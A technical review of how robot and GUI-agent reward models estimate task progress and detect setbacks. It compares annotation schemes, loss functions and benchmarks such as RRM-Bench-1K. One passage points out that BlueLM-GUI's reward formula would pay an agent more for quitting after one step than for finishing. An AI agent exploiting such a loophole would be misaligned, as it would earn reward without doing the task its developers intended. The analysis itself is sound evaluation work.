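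Later systems also learn from more than a failed run's outcome. *UI-Voyager* (2026) looks for the point where a failed run diverges from a successful one, and uses the successful run to supervise the agent's individual steps. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026) gives failed runs partial credit for reaching milestones, and updates the milestones as the agent improves. By contrast, *Adaptation of Computer Use Agents to New Software with User Manuals* (2026) rewards the agent for success alone, and uses the evaluator's progress score only as a consistency check.

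*BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes a phone agent whose reward comes from a language model acting as a judge. The judge decides how many sub-goals a task needs and how many the agent reached, and the reward for the run is

R = 0.5 × (sub-goals reached / sub-goals needed) + 0.5 × (sub-goals needed / steps taken)

An agent that reaches three of four sub-goals in eight steps gets 0.375 + 0.25, or 0.625. The second term is meant to discourage detours, but as written it rewards agents too highly for giving up early. An agent that stopped after one step with nothing done would get 0 + 2, twice the reward for a perfect four-step run, so the system presumably needs a cap or some other safeguard.

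The judge also rates every action as +1 if it was necessary, 0 if it was harmless but useless, and −1 if it pushed the task off course. In the bookmark example, scrolling down would get 0 and going back would get −1. These ratings can therefore mark the setback that the recipe labels miss, if the judge detects it.

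## Marking where progress was lost in real attempts

Marking when a robot drops a cup is easier than estimating how much progress was lost, so Nie and colleagues don't ask annotators for a number. They train their estimator, Event2Reward, only to score the scene after the drop lower than the scene before it. In *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, Wang and colleagues instead train their estimator, REMORA, on numbers that a fixed rule computes from the marked interval.

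### Recording only the order

For each event, Event2Reward's annotators record its type, the stretch of video it covers and a reference frame, which shows what the robot had achieved beforehand. If the robot recovers, they also mark a frame in which it has restored that state. There are four types:

| Event | Example | What the estimates must do |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stall | The gripper closes on air several times beside the cup, then grasps it | Stay close to the reference |
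| Regression and recovery | The cup slips, and the robot picks it up again | Fall below both the reference and the recovered state |
| No further progress | The robot holds the cup in front of the shelf until time runs out | Stay at or below the reference |
| Unrecovered regression | The cup slips and stays on the table | Fall below the reference |

Each type has its own hinge loss, which is zero when the estimates are in the right order and grows with the square of the error when they are not. Let p be the estimate for a frame during the event, a the estimate for the reference frame and r the estimate for the recovered state. Let [x]₊ be x if x is positive and 0 otherwise.

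- **Progress stall:** [|p − a| − 0.02]₊²
- **Regression and recovery:** [p − min(a, r) + m]₊²
- **No further progress:** [p − a]₊²
- **Unrecovered regression:** [p − a + 0.1]₊²

The margin m is normally 0.1. Suppose the estimator gives 0.60 before the cup slips, 0.55 while it lies on the table and 0.58 once the robot has lifted it again. The lower of the two outer estimates is 0.58, so the loss is (0.55 − 0.58 + 0.1)², or 0.0049. The loss is zero if the middle estimate is 0.48 or lower. The margin is a training setting, so an estimate of 0.48 doesn't mean that dropping the cup undid a tenth of the task.

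Near the start of a task, the estimate may have little room to fall below the reference. For events with a recovery, m is therefore the smaller of 0.1 and half the lower outer estimate. If both outer estimates are 0.12, for instance, the middle one only has to fall to 0.06.

Training adjusts only the estimates for frames during the event. It treats a and r as fixed in each update, although the model recomputes them as it learns. This keeps the loss from simply raising the score of the frame before the drop, but it also means the loss cannot directly keep that score from falling.

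Time labels on clean successes set the overall scale of the progress estimates. Frames in event comparisons get no time labels. In the main joint training stage, half of the examples come from attempts with events. About 3.5% of all examples show a regression followed by a recovery, while 23.5% show no further progress. The model is therefore trained far more on keeping its estimate down after a failure than on raising it again when the robot recovers.

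### Labelling about 100,000 recordings

The raw collection has 99,198 records of real robots from RoboArena, RoboChallenge and other sources. Nie and colleagues kept 72,592 attempts, of which nearly 47,000 were failures. They labelled them as follows:

1. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general vision-language model, scanned each attempt for possible events.
2. The same model looked at more closely spaced frames around each candidate to refine its timing and check whether the robot later recovered.
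3. A person labelled each attempt that ended up in the dataset without seeing the model's labels.
4. Another reviewer examined the attempts on which the two sets of labels conflicted or left something unresolved.

On the 8,146 attempts from RoboArena, the model's main category matched the person's 87.56% of the time. About 90% of these attempts were failures, so the choice was probably often between two categories, no further progress and unrecovered regression. This makes the agreement somewhat less impressive than if all four categories had been equally common.

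The model and the person can also agree on the category but disagree on the timing. Reviewers examined 1,370 attempts, including 357 on which the two had chosen the same category but differed on something else or left required information unresolved. The reviewers usually sided with the person, supporting the person's labels in 1,079 cases and the model's in 230. They revised both sets of labels in 47 cases and could not resolve the other 14.

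Independent auditors also checked 800 of the 6,776 attempts without a conflict and corrected 26 of them, or about 3%. But the test for timing conflicts was loose, because it flagged only differences of at least a tenth of the attempt's length. In a 40-second attempt, the model and the person could place the same drop almost four seconds apart without triggering a review. Nie and colleagues limit the harm by using only frames that visibly support the comparison.

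### Correct order on a collapsed scale

To find out what the order labels add, Nie and colleagues trained several versions of an estimator on attempts at ten simulated tasks. All the versions started from a model trained on time labels from 2,000 clean successes, then trained for another 2,000 updates with different labels.

The first test used 46 held-out attempts in which the robot lost progress and never regained it. For each attempt, Nie and colleagues compared the estimate at the reference frame with estimates at 16 later frames, starting 1.5 seconds after the reference. A comparison counted as correct if the later estimate was lower by any amount. The second test measured the gap between the highest and lowest estimates within an attempt, averaged over 103 held-out attempts.

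| Labels in the additional training | Comparisons in the right order | Average output range |
|---|---|---|
| Time labels | 41.62% | 0.5928 |
| Time labels and preferences between whole attempts | 48.57% | 0.5676 |
| Order labels | 58.86% | 0.0021 |
| Time labels and order labels | 54.47% | 0.5097 |
| Same data mix as the row above, with the order loss switched off | 44.89% | 0.5816 |

The version trained only on order labels gave the most correct comparisons, but its estimates spanned a range of only about 0.002. In one failed attempt, it placed 15 of the 16 later frames below the reference, with all its estimates between 0.0013 and 0.0036. Reward shaping with these values would give the robot almost no reward for advancing and almost no penalty for losing progress.

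The loss probably explains the collapse. An estimator that gives 0 to every frame incurs no loss for stalls, for attempts with no further progress or for regressions with a recovery, because the margin for recoveries also shrinks to zero. It incurs a loss of only 0.1², or 0.01, for each unrecovered regression. Without time labels to raise the estimates for successful frames, the estimator can reach a low loss by giving low scores everywhere. Multiplying the outputs by a few hundred would restore the range, but it would also magnify any noise, and Nie and colleagues did not try it.

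The estimator trained on both kinds of label kept a range of 0.5097 and ordered 54.47% of comparisons correctly. The fairest baseline, trained on the same data mix without the order loss, reached 44.89%, so the order loss added about ten percentage points. It also improved accuracy on these comparisons more than preferences between whole attempts did, and Nie and colleagues found that policies learned faster with it.

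The joint version's average of 54.47% is still poor, only slightly better than the roughly 50% that random estimates would score. A model trained on time labels falls below 50% because its estimates tend to keep rising after progress is lost. The order labels mostly corrected that bias, but the joint version still failed to lower its estimate in nearly half of the comparisons.

### Turning an error into numbers

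REMORA needs stage boundaries as well as marked errors. In one of its tasks, a robot grasps a medicine bottle, turns it so that a camera can read its code, places it in a basket and returns to its starting pose. Each of these four stages gets a fixed share of the progress scale, based on how long it takes in episodes without mistakes. Within a stage, the target rises in a straight line until an error begins. Wang and colleagues then apply two formulas:

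- fall per frame = the smaller of (slope before the error) and (progress before the error / length of the error)
- climb per frame = (progress at the end of the stage − progress after the error) / frames left in the stage

Suppose progress is 0.5 and rising by 0.005 per frame when a 60-frame error begins. After the error, 110 frames remain before a stage boundary at 0.75.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
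|---|---|---|
| Steepest fall that keeps progress at or above 0 | 0.5 / 60 | 0.0083 per frame |
| Fall during the error | The smaller of 0.005 and 0.0083 | 0.005 per frame |
| Progress after the error | 0.5 − 60 × 0.005 | 0.2 |
| Climb to the boundary | (0.75 − 0.2) / 110 | 0.005 per frame |

The climb matches the original slope only because of the numbers in this example. If the robot had recovered faster, reaching the boundary in 55 frames, the target would have climbed by 0.01 per frame. The limit on the fall matters early in a task. At a progress of 0.12, the same error would lower the target by 0.002 per frame, so that it reached exactly 0.

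This rule makes the size of the loss depend on how long the marked error lasts. If the robot drops a bottle, the target falls by 0.05 when the error lasts 10 frames and by 0.3 when it lasts 60, even if the bottle lands in the same place. The target also declines steadily during the error, although the bottle's actual fall may take only a few frames.

The rule can also take away credit for earlier stages. If the stage in the example had begun at 0.4, the target would still fall to 0.2, as though the robot had undone part of the previous stage. This happens whenever the error lasts longer than the stage's rise before it, unless the limit stops the fall first.

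*Grana* (Cao, Zheng et al., 2026) uses a rule that avoids both problems. A physical failure immediately resets progress on the current subtask to zero but keeps credit for finished subtasks. In one example, a robot assembling a model airplane has completed six of nine subtasks and is inserting a screw. It drops the screw after 8.3 seconds, when the target has reached 0.76, and the target falls to 6/9, or 0.67. The target stays there for 19 seconds while the robot fetches a drill, puts it back and reaches for the screw again. It then climbs to 7/9 as the robot inserts the screw. If annotators marked all 19 seconds as an error under REMORA's rule, the target would sink below 0.67, even though the first six subtasks were still complete.

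Grana's rule needs more preparation, however. Cao and colleagues compared successful screw insertions with deliberate failures in more than 20 trials to decide how far an interrupted attempt had got. They then capped progress before a failure at 0.95 and set the time to reach that cap at nine seconds. The rule also assumes that a failure never undoes earlier subtasks, so the target would be too high if the falling screw knocked a wing off the airplane.

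Some evidence suggests that training on these targets helps an estimator respond to failures. Cao and colleagues trained Robometer on its original targets and on theirs, then measured how often the estimate dipped within three seconds of a marked failure and was higher again after the recovery. Their targets raised this share from 60% to 70% on the airplane task and from 49% to 85% on a model-car task. A dip of any size counts, so random estimates would pass roughly 60% of the time. The car result is therefore much more convincing than the airplane result.

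### What REMORA learned from ReSTEP

Wang and colleagues trained and tested REMORA on ReSTEP, their dataset of the parcel and bottle recordings mentioned earlier. It has 3,156 episodes, or about 15.7 hours of robot operation, labeled with stage boundaries and errors.

| Source | Episodes | Episodes with mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Parcels, operated by people | 1,953 | 18 |
| Bottles, operated by people | 959 | 66 |
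| Bottles, run by a policy with human corrections | 244 | 179 |
| Total | 3,156 | 263 |

Mistakes occurred in 73% of the episodes in which a policy was running, compared with 7% of the human-operated bottle episodes and 1% of the parcel episodes. A developer who wants to collect real setbacks would therefore get far more per hour by letting a policy act and stepping in when it fails.

REMORA's rule relies on every episode in ReSTEP ending in success, because the climb has to end at the next stage boundary and an attempt that never recovers doesn't reach one. A developer would need another rule for a bottle that rolls out of reach, whereas Event2Reward has an event type for this case.

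REMORA also differs from most estimators in how it arrives at a single number, because it first assigns probabilities to 201 progress values. In the earlier example of a frame that could come from a stage at 0.2 or 0.8, the probabilities can form two peaks, and REMORA picks the one closest to its previous estimate. If the previous estimate was 0.75, the new one would be 0.8. If the robot then dropped the bottle and the upper peak disappeared, the estimate would fall to 0.2. A leftover peak near the old value could delay this fall.

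Wang and colleagues compared this reading with the median of the same probabilities, and with SARM trained on the same targets. The rank correlation in this table compares the estimates with those targets, which fall during errors. Unlike VOC, it therefore doesn't give higher scores to estimators for ignoring setbacks.

| Test set | Estimator | Average error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
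| Parcels | REMORA, nearest peak | 0.0110 | 0.999 |
| Parcels | REMORA, median | 0.0109 | 0.999 |
| Parcels | SARM | 0.0177 | 0.988 |
| Bottles | REMORA, nearest peak | 0.0331 | 0.959 |
| Bottles | REMORA, median | 0.0604 | 0.870 |
| Bottles | SARM | 0.0347 | 0.978 |

On the bottle task, REMORA's average error was only slightly lower than SARM's, and SARM ordered progress better. REMORA's clearest advantage was smoothness, as the average error in its frame-to-frame changes of slope was about two thirds lower than SARM's on both tasks.

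Reading the nearest peak nearly halved the error on the bottles but made almost no difference on the parcels. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the number of mistakes in each test set, since 25 of the 120 bottle episodes contained a mistake, compared with one of the 196 parcel episodes. That is plausible, but the two tasks also differ in other ways that could make progress ambiguous. Comparing the bottle results for episodes with and without mistakes would have been a better test.

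The parcel test set contains only one mistake, so it provides almost no evidence of how either estimator handles setbacks. Even in the bottle task, error frames make up only about 3% of the frames that belong to a stage, so an estimator could miss many of them and still have a low average error. Wang and colleagues plot one bottle episode in which REMORA follows the fall and recovery more closely than SARM, but they don't report results for the error frames alone. They also don't train a version without the error labels, so we can't tell how much those labels helped.

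### Marking retries and transitions

Qin and colleagues ask for less annotation than either system. For their estimator, ReTVL, annotators mark only the moment when the robot starts to correct a mistake. The model learns that frames next to this moment should score lower than frames up to about two seconds before or after it. Time labels cover the rest of the video. For a frame with the higher correct value V₊ and one with the lower correct value V₋, the loss is

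L = −w × log σ((V₊ − V₋) / 0.1)

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The weight w is smaller for pairs that reach further from the marked moment. With w = 1, two equal estimates give a loss of 0.69, and a gap of 0.3 in the right direction gives 0.05.

Qin and colleagues make the most direct comparison between training on order and training on numbers. They trained another version of ReTVL on time labels with artificial drops around the same marked moments, then tested both versions on 20 held-out attempts for each of four real-robot tasks.

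| Measure | Order | Numeric drops |
|---|---|---|
| How well large falls in the estimate pick out marked retries (1 is perfect) | 0.797 | 0.510 |
| Retries scored below the period just before them | 74% | 49% |
| Retries scored below the period just after them | 97% | 74% |
| VOC on clean successes | 0.987 | 0.994 |

Training on order worked much better here than training on numbers, though the difference did not show up in VOC. Qin and colleagues suspect that the numeric version memorised the shape of the drops without learning what a mistake looks like. But the measures in the first three rows test almost exactly what the pairwise loss trains, which favours that version. The comparison also covers only one way of setting the numbers, and a rule based on stages, like Grana's, might do better.

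Robometer matched the numeric version's VOC of 0.994, but it scored only 9% of retries below the period just before them.

When Qin and colleagues removed the time labels and kept only the comparisons, VOC fell to 0.929, but the estimates still ordered retries well. They don't report the output range, so this result can't be compared directly with the collapse in Event2Reward. However, ReTVL's loss has a safeguard that Event2Reward's lacks, because it raises the estimate for the better frame as well as lowering the estimate for the worse one.

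The start of a correction is also easy to locate. Three annotators differed by an average of 0.19 seconds on it, compared with 0.51 seconds on the start of the mistake and 0.66 seconds on the end of the recovery. The drawback is that Qin and colleagues leave out collisions, long detours with the wrong object, corrections that don't work and objects that fall out of reach.

*ARM* (Mao, Yu et al., 2026) labels short transitions as progressing (+1), stagnant (0) or regressing (−1). Its estimator learns to predict these labels, and a separate output detects when the task is complete. Adding up the predictions gives a progress curve. For example, the sequence +1, +1, −1, 0, +1, +1 has running totals of 1, 2, 1, 1, 2 and 3. Scaled so that the completed task counts as 1, these totals become 0.33, 0.67, 0.33, 0.33, 0.67 and 1.

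These labels don't record how much progress the robot lost. A slipped corner and a towel that falls completely open both count as −1 if they take the same time. Cao and colleagues object that a curve built this way falls only gradually after a sudden loss, and that a long regression can erase credit for finished subtasks. Mao and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.0014 for ARM, compared with 0.0059 for SARM, but they tested ARM on a single towel-folding task.

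### Choosing between order and numbers

The reported annotation costs give a rough idea of the effort involved:

| System | What annotators mark | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|
| Event2Reward | Event type, interval, reference and recovery | About 12 seconds per attempt |
| ReTVL | The start of each correction | About 43 seconds per attempt |
| ARM | The direction of each transition | 250 samples in eight hours |
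| Grana | Subtask boundaries and outcomes, and poor or failed execution | 1.5 minutes per minute of video |
| REMORA | Stage boundaries and error intervals | Not reported |

These figures can't be used to rank the methods, because the videos and tools were different. The Event2Reward figure comes from sets of five attempts, and the large Event2Reward dataset needed much more checking. Comparisons within a study are more useful. Cao and colleagues found that scoring progress directly took 2.6 minutes per minute of video, and reviewers accepted 76% of the results without changes. With Grana's labels, the time fell to 1.5 minutes and acceptance rose to 90%. It is therefore better to have people mark events and to use a rule to calculate progress scores from them.

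The studies differ on whether marking subtask boundaries or judging execution is faster. In Mao and colleagues' test, annotators labelled 250 samples by direction in the time they needed to divide 100 into subtasks. Cao and colleagues found that marking subtask boundaries alone was slightly faster than marking poor and failed execution (1.1 minutes versus 1.4). Developers can time both on a few of their own videos before choosing.

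Order is the better choice when the data cover many tasks or include many attempts that never recover. It needs no list of stages, and it suits reward shaping, where a loss mainly has to produce a negative reward. In the earlier example with γ = 0.99, an estimate that falls from 0.6 to 0.5 when the cup drops gives a reward of about −0.11. That is weaker than the −0.30 from a fall to 0.3, but it has the right sign. The developer should still train on time labels alongside the comparisons and check the output range before using the estimates as rewards.

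Numeric labels make more sense when one robot repeats a task with fixed stages and the value itself matters. For example, a monitor might call an operator when progress stays below 0.4, or a learning algorithm might use the estimate as the reward at every step, as ReWiND does. An estimator trained on order could give the same dropped cup 0.5 in one attempt and 0.2 in another without being penalized in training, which would make a fixed threshold unreliable. If the robot usually has to restart the current stage after a drop, Grana's reset represents the lost progress better than REMORA's gradual fall.

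If the intended use isn't settled, annotators should mark the events, their reference and recovery frames, and the stage boundaries, but no progress values. The developer can derive both comparisons and numeric targets from those marks, and can later change how they are derived without anyone rewatching the videos.

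## Testing whether the estimate falls when work is undone

Annotated setbacks are useful for testing estimators as well as training them. In one recording from RRM-Bench-1K, the benchmark Liang and colleagues published with their survey, a robot putting books back on a shelf sweeps the shelf, and the book already on it, off the table. The survey plots nine models' estimates for this recording. Five of the estimates drop to 0.05 or below. Those of VLAC-Cut and PRIMO-R1 end higher than before the accident, and Flora-Rewarder's stays near 0.5. Yet these three models have a much higher VOC than the smallest Robo-Dopamine model, whose estimate does drop.

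### A correct fall can lower VOC

In a clean success, progress never falls, so VOC can't show whether the estimate would. In a success with a setback, VOC favours the wrong answer. Suppose a robot drops a cup on the way to a shelf and then recovers:

| | Grasps cup | Lifts it | Drops it | Lifts it again | Nears shelf | Places it | VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate that follows the cup | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.71 |
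| Estimate that ignores the drop | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

The first estimator is right at every frame and gets the lower score.

A progress estimator can have a high VOC even if its estimate cannot fall when work is undone. Flora-Rewarder, a reward model from NVIDIA, is an example. To produce a progress curve, *FLORA* grades each step 0, 0.5 or 1 for quality, adds up the grades so far, and scales the total by a grade for the whole attempt. No step has a negative grade, so the curve can level off but never fall. Its VOC is still 0.989 on familiar datasets and 0.996 on unfamiliar ones.

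Among the 18 specialised models that Liang and colleagues tested with one camera, VOC was only weakly correlated with how well a model detected falls (rank correlation 0.38). In 52 of the 153 pairs of models, the one with the higher VOC was worse at detecting falls.

### A test procedure

A better test needs videos in which time and progress part, and a score that doesn't let the many rises hide the few falls. The following procedure is based largely on RRM-Bench-1K:

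1. **Hold out natural failures.** Use whole attempts by learned policies, and keep every camera view of an attempt on the same side of the split. Otherwise the estimator may already have seen the accident from another angle.
2. **Label the task state.** Write down which conditions earn credit and what takes it away, then mark when each one is met or lost. A rule can turn these marks into a progress curve.
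3. **Label what each camera shows.** An estimator can't be expected to detect a drop that happens out of view.
4. **Score rises and falls separately.** Compare the estimates at fixed intervals, such as once a second, and classify each change as a rise, a fall or no change.
5. **Separate the falls by cause.** Detecting a dropped cup doesn't imply detecting a cup on the wrong shelf.
6. **Run trivial predictors on the same videos.** They show which scores an estimator could get without watching.

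For step 4, precision is the share of predicted falls that are real, and recall is the share of real falls that the model predicts. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On RRM-Bench-1K, Robometer has a precision of 0.181 and a recall of 0.263, which give an F1 of 0.214. It detects about 450 of the test's 1,702 falls, but it also predicts about 2,000 falls while progress is rising.

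The first control is a clock that reports only elapsed time. It has a perfect VOC, but its F1 score for falls is 0. The second control always answers "rising". Since about 90% of the changes in RRM-Bench-1K are rises, it is right about 90% of the time. Its Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for rises and falls, is still 0.474, better than nine of the 18 single-camera specialised models.

A useful third control is a predictor that always answers "falling". It has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.098, so its falling F1 is about 0.18. Any falling F1 near that value is weak evidence that the model detects setbacks.

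These scores use only the direction of each change, so a fall of 0.001 counts as much as a fall of 0.5. The Event2Reward version whose estimates collapsed to a range of about 0.002 could do well on such a test and still be useless as a reward. A developer should also report the estimator's output range and the size of its falls.

### What RRM-Bench-1K contains

The recordings come from RoboChallenge, a platform that runs learned policies on real robots and scores the results. Liang and colleagues drew 1,500 candidates with zero, partial and full scores from more than 44,000 finished attempts. Annotators screened these and kept enough to make 1,117 videos, covering 52 tasks and five types of robot.

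There are far fewer separate attempts, because one attempt can supply up to three camera views, as well as shorter tasks such as putting back one book instead of all of them. Progress falls at least once in 122 attempts, which is more than half, so there are fewer than 244 in total.

For each task, annotators list the objects, destinations and prerequisites that matter. A model then proposes events, and the annotators check them against the video and add any the model missed. A program converts the events into a progress curve. If the robot places a book and later knocks it down, the credit for that book disappears. If the task only requires an action, such as pressing a button, the credit stays after the robot moves away.

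Four suites collect the cases that are rare in ordinary test data:

| Suite | Example | What the estimator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Action–Effect | The robot makes a watering motion but the plant stays dry | Score it below an attempt that waters the plant |
| Semantic/Ordered Constraint | The robot puts a product in the wrong basket | Score it below a correct placement |
| Persistence/Reversal | The robot shelves a book, then knocks it down | Lower the score when the book falls |
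| Visibility | The camera faces a closed drawer front while the robot puts an object inside | Signal that it can't judge |

Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators. Nineteen are specialised models built with 14 methods, seven are general vision-language models, and one is a decision model that returns probabilities over fixed answers. They queried the general models in two ways. In a pair query, they showed the model two frames one second apart and asked which was further along. In a sequence query, they showed it the whole video and asked for a progress percentage at every frame.

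No evaluator could report that the camera view was insufficient. On a successful attempt to put a bottle opener in a drawer, Claude Opus 5.5 gave a final progress estimate of 1.00 from the front camera and 0.04 from the wrist camera. A robot trained with the wrist-camera estimate as its reward would get almost nothing for this success.

### How models with different negatives scored

The test has 17,381 one-second changes in which progress rises or falls, and about 98 in every 1,000 are real falls. The last column below shows the number of false alarms per 1,000 changes, calculated from precision and recall.

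| Model | Negatives in its training | Precision | Recall | Falling F1 | False alarms per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward, 4B | Cut videos, changed instructions, some real failures | 0.209 | 0.044 | 0.072 | 16 |
| VLAC, 8B | Swapped frames | 0.120 | 0.285 | 0.169 | 205 |
| Robometer, 4B | Rewound clips, wrong tasks, failed attempts | 0.181 | 0.263 | 0.214 | 117 |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0, 4B, one camera | Synthetic negatives, failures and recoveries | 0.158 | 0.518 | 0.242 | 270 |
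| Robo-Dopamine 2.0, 4B, several cameras | The same | 0.219 | 0.567 | 0.316 | 198 |
| Flora-Rewarder, 27B | Failed and poor actions labelled by people | 0.172 | 0.472 | 0.252 | 222 |
| VLAC-Cut, 30B | Attempts with failures, setbacks and recoveries | 0.276 | 0.268 | 0.272 | 69 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, pair query | No known progress training | 0.326 | 0.355 | 0.340 | 72 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, sequence query | The same | 0.736 | 0.244 | 0.366 | 9 |
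| Always "falling" | None | 0.098 | 1.000 | 0.178 | 902 |

The models in the table differ in their successful training data, size, backbone and output as well as their negatives, so their scores alone don't establish that real setbacks work better than rewinding, or rewinding better than cut videos. RoboReward can only give one of five grades, which would limit its score whatever it had trained on. VLAC-Cut does better than VLAC, but it is also several times larger. Robo-Dopamine 2.0 does better than the original, but its developers added execution history as well as new negatives.

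Size alone probably doesn't explain much, at least within a model family. Where Liang and colleagues tested two sizes of the same model, the larger one's Macro-F1 was between 0.007 lower and 0.027 higher. The backbone may matter more, since GPT-6.1 Sol, a general model from OpenAI, got the highest score.

The ablations of ReWiND and Robometer changed the negatives while keeping the model fixed, but they measured how well the estimates ranked whole attempts, which is a different skill from detecting when work is undone. When Liang and colleagues kept the 10% of attempts with the highest final scores from RoboReward, 93% were complete successes, compared with 47% for a random selection. RoboReward nevertheless had the lowest falling F1 of any specialised evaluator.

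None of the benchmark's comparisons shows what one kind of negative example contributes. To find out, a developer would have to train the same backbone several times on the same successes, adding an equal number of a different kind of negative to each version and none to one. The developer could then compare the versions' scores for detecting falling progress on held-out natural failures.

Part of Robo-Dopamine 2.0's improvement with several cameras may come from using its three image slots as intended, since Liang and colleagues filled all three with the same picture in the one-camera test. General models also gain from extra views. On 205 clips with three synchronised cameras, GPT-6.1 Sol's falling F1 rose from 0.348 to 0.514 when it answered pair queries with all three views.

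### Unchanged output, spurious falls and missed falls

A low falling F1 can have three quite different causes.

RoboReward's estimate stays the same across 73% of the changes. Its grades are too far apart to register most events, so the grade often doesn't change after a dropped cup. When the grade does fall, it is right about twice as often as chance.

Most specialised models have the opposite problem and predict falls too often. Fifteen of the 18 predict a fall on 14–44% of the changes, although fewer than 10% of them are actually falls. The median model predicts a fall in a quarter of the cases where the robot is making progress. Some of these false falls are probably small noise, because Liang and colleagues don't smooth the estimates or ignore tiny changes.

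**Missed falls.** General models answering sequence queries rarely lower their estimates. They predict a fall on only 2–4% of changes and detect 8–24% of real falls. When they do predict a fall, they are often correct. GPT-6.1 Sol's predicted falls are correct 74% of the time with sequence queries and 33% with pair queries.

Whether false alarms or missed setbacks are worse depends on the use. Suppose a monitor calls an operator whenever the estimate falls. Robo-Dopamine 2.0 with several cameras would raise a false alarm about once every five seconds in which progress changes, and the operator would soon ignore the alarms. GPT-6.1 Sol with sequence queries would raise one about every two minutes, but it would miss three quarters of the setbacks. It also couldn't run live as tested, because a sequence query includes later frames.

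When the estimate is used as a reward, a false alarm penalises a useful action, and a missed fall lets an accident go unpenalised. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, but a developer may want to weight them differently. The developer could count only falls larger than some threshold, such as 0.05, and plot precision and recall as the threshold changes. The plot would show whether an estimator's false alarms are mostly small noise that a filter could remove. Filtering won't help if the false falls are as large as the correct ones.

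### Drops, lost achievements and wrong places

The 1,702 falls in RRM-Bench-1K have very different causes:

| Cause | Falls | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A failed attempt ends | 863 | 50.7% |
| The robot drops or badly releases an object | 704 | 41.4% |
| An achieved condition is lost | 66 | 3.9% |
| An object ends up in the wrong place | 54 | 3.2% |
| The action finishes without its effect | 15 | 0.9% |

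The largest group depends partly on a labelling choice. The program gives provisional credit while the robot attempts a step, then removes it if the attempt fails. If a gripper closes beside a cup, for example, the labelled progress may rise during the attempt and fall at the end, even though the cup never moved. An estimator that stayed flat would arguably be right, and it would match the annotation rules of Nie and colleagues, but RRM-Bench-1K would count a missed fall. The overall F1 therefore partly measures agreement with this labelling choice.

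The smaller groups are easier to interpret, provided we compare each group's recall with how often the model predicts a fall across all changes. A model that predicted falls at random on 40% of the changes would detect about 40% of the falls from every cause.

By this standard, Robometer responds well to lost achievements. It detects 55% of them, 40 percentage points above its overall rate of predicting falls. The 8B version of Robo-Dopamine 2.0 detects 68%, which is 35 points above its own overall rate. VLAC-Cut, the best single-camera specialised model overall, detects only 15%, and RoboReward detects none. But these 66 falls come from seven attempts, so one unusual accident could change the figures considerably.

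Robometer's training includes rewound clips, which also show a finished step being undone. A book coming off a shelf looks more like a rewound clip than a cup slipping from a gripper does. This resemblance may be why Robometer does better here than on falls in general, although the comparison with other models can't confirm it.

Wrong placements are harder to detect. The general models detect 4–35% of them with pair queries and at most 6% with sequence queries. None exceeds its own overall rate by more than four points on wrong placements, whereas all of them exceed it by at least 10 points after drops and bad releases. The specialised models miss at least half of the wrong placements, but Robometer and the smaller VLAC still exceed their own overall rates by 19 points.

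A drop looks like an accident even to someone who doesn't know the task, but gently placing a product in the wrong basket looks like success unless the observer checks the instruction. In one recording of this kind of mistake, Claude Opus 5.5 raises its estimate to 1.00. Across the Semantic/Ordered Constraint suite, 19 of 26 evaluators have a lower Macro-F1 than the predictor that always answers "rising".

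A developer who reports only one score for all falls would hardly notice this weakness, because an estimator that missed all 54 wrong placements could still detect 97% of the falls.

### Reversed playback is an easier test

Natural setbacks take a lot of work to label, so a convenient test is to play successful videos backwards and check whether the estimate falls. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) includes both this test and one with staged failures. Its benchmark has 2,792 test recordings of 35 simulated and real tasks, all made by operators controlling the robot.

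In the reversal test, a video plays forwards and then backwards as one continuous clip. The score is the average of two rank correlations, one between the estimate and rising progress in the first half, and one between the estimate and falling progress in the second. An estimator that only tracks elapsed time gets 1 on the first half and −1 on the second, for an average of 0.

The other test compares three versions of the same accident: the robot carries on without fixing the mistake, fixes it, or tries to fix it and fails. The estimate passes a version only if it moves in the required direction at every stage. For the failed repair, it must fall during the accident, rise during the attempt and fall again once the attempt has clearly failed. If each direction were a coin flip, the pass rate would be about 17%.

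| Model | VOC | Reversal score | Staged failures passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPReward, 32B | 0.94 | 0.25 | 16% |
| Robometer, 4B | 0.86 | 0.89 | 25% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.99 | 0.96 | 33% |
| RoboFAC, 7B | 0.20 | 0.37 | 34% |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0, 8B, given one demonstration | 0.93 | 0.94 | 39% |

The reversal test can expose an estimator that mostly follows time. TOPReward, which uses a general model's probability that the task is complete, has a VOC of 0.94 but a reversal score of only 0.25. A high reversal score is much less informative than a low one. Robometer scores 0.89 on reversal after training on rewound clips, yet it passes only a quarter of the staged-failure tests. RoboFAC, trained to analyse robot failures, does poorly on both playback tests but passes more staged-failure tests than any other model that hasn't seen a demonstration.

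The pass rates are low partly because one wrong direction fails the whole version. The required directions are also debatable. If an estimator followed the annotation rules of Nie and colleagues, its estimate could stay flat until a repair succeeded, and Liu and colleagues would mark that wrong.

The results on failed repairs are more informative than the overall rate. TOPReward, Flora-Rewarder and Robo-Dopamine 2.0 raise their estimates during a repair attempt more reliably than they lower them when it fails. The estimates seem to respond to the attempt itself, but often not to whether it worked. A test set containing only successful recoveries would not reveal this.

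### Finding the steps that fail

*FLORA* tests a related ability, finding the moments when a robot acts badly. Its DenseRewardBench has 40 recordings of two-armed robots, and the model's step-level training excluded these recordings. People labelled each step as normal, suboptimal or a failure. Suboptimal steps are clumsy or hesitant but recoverable, while failures cause serious damage, are unsafe, or make the task impossible to finish.

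The scored data contain 3,942 normal steps, 619 suboptimal ones and 300 failures. Flora-Rewarder labels 53.3% of the failures correctly, or about 160. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the ten general models, labels 11.7% correctly, and GPT-6 Astra labels none correctly.

Flora-Rewarder also labels about 11% of the normal steps as failures. Because normal steps are 13 times as common as failures, this produces roughly 430 false alarms. Even if the model never mistook a suboptimal step for a failure, only about 27% of its failure labels would be right.

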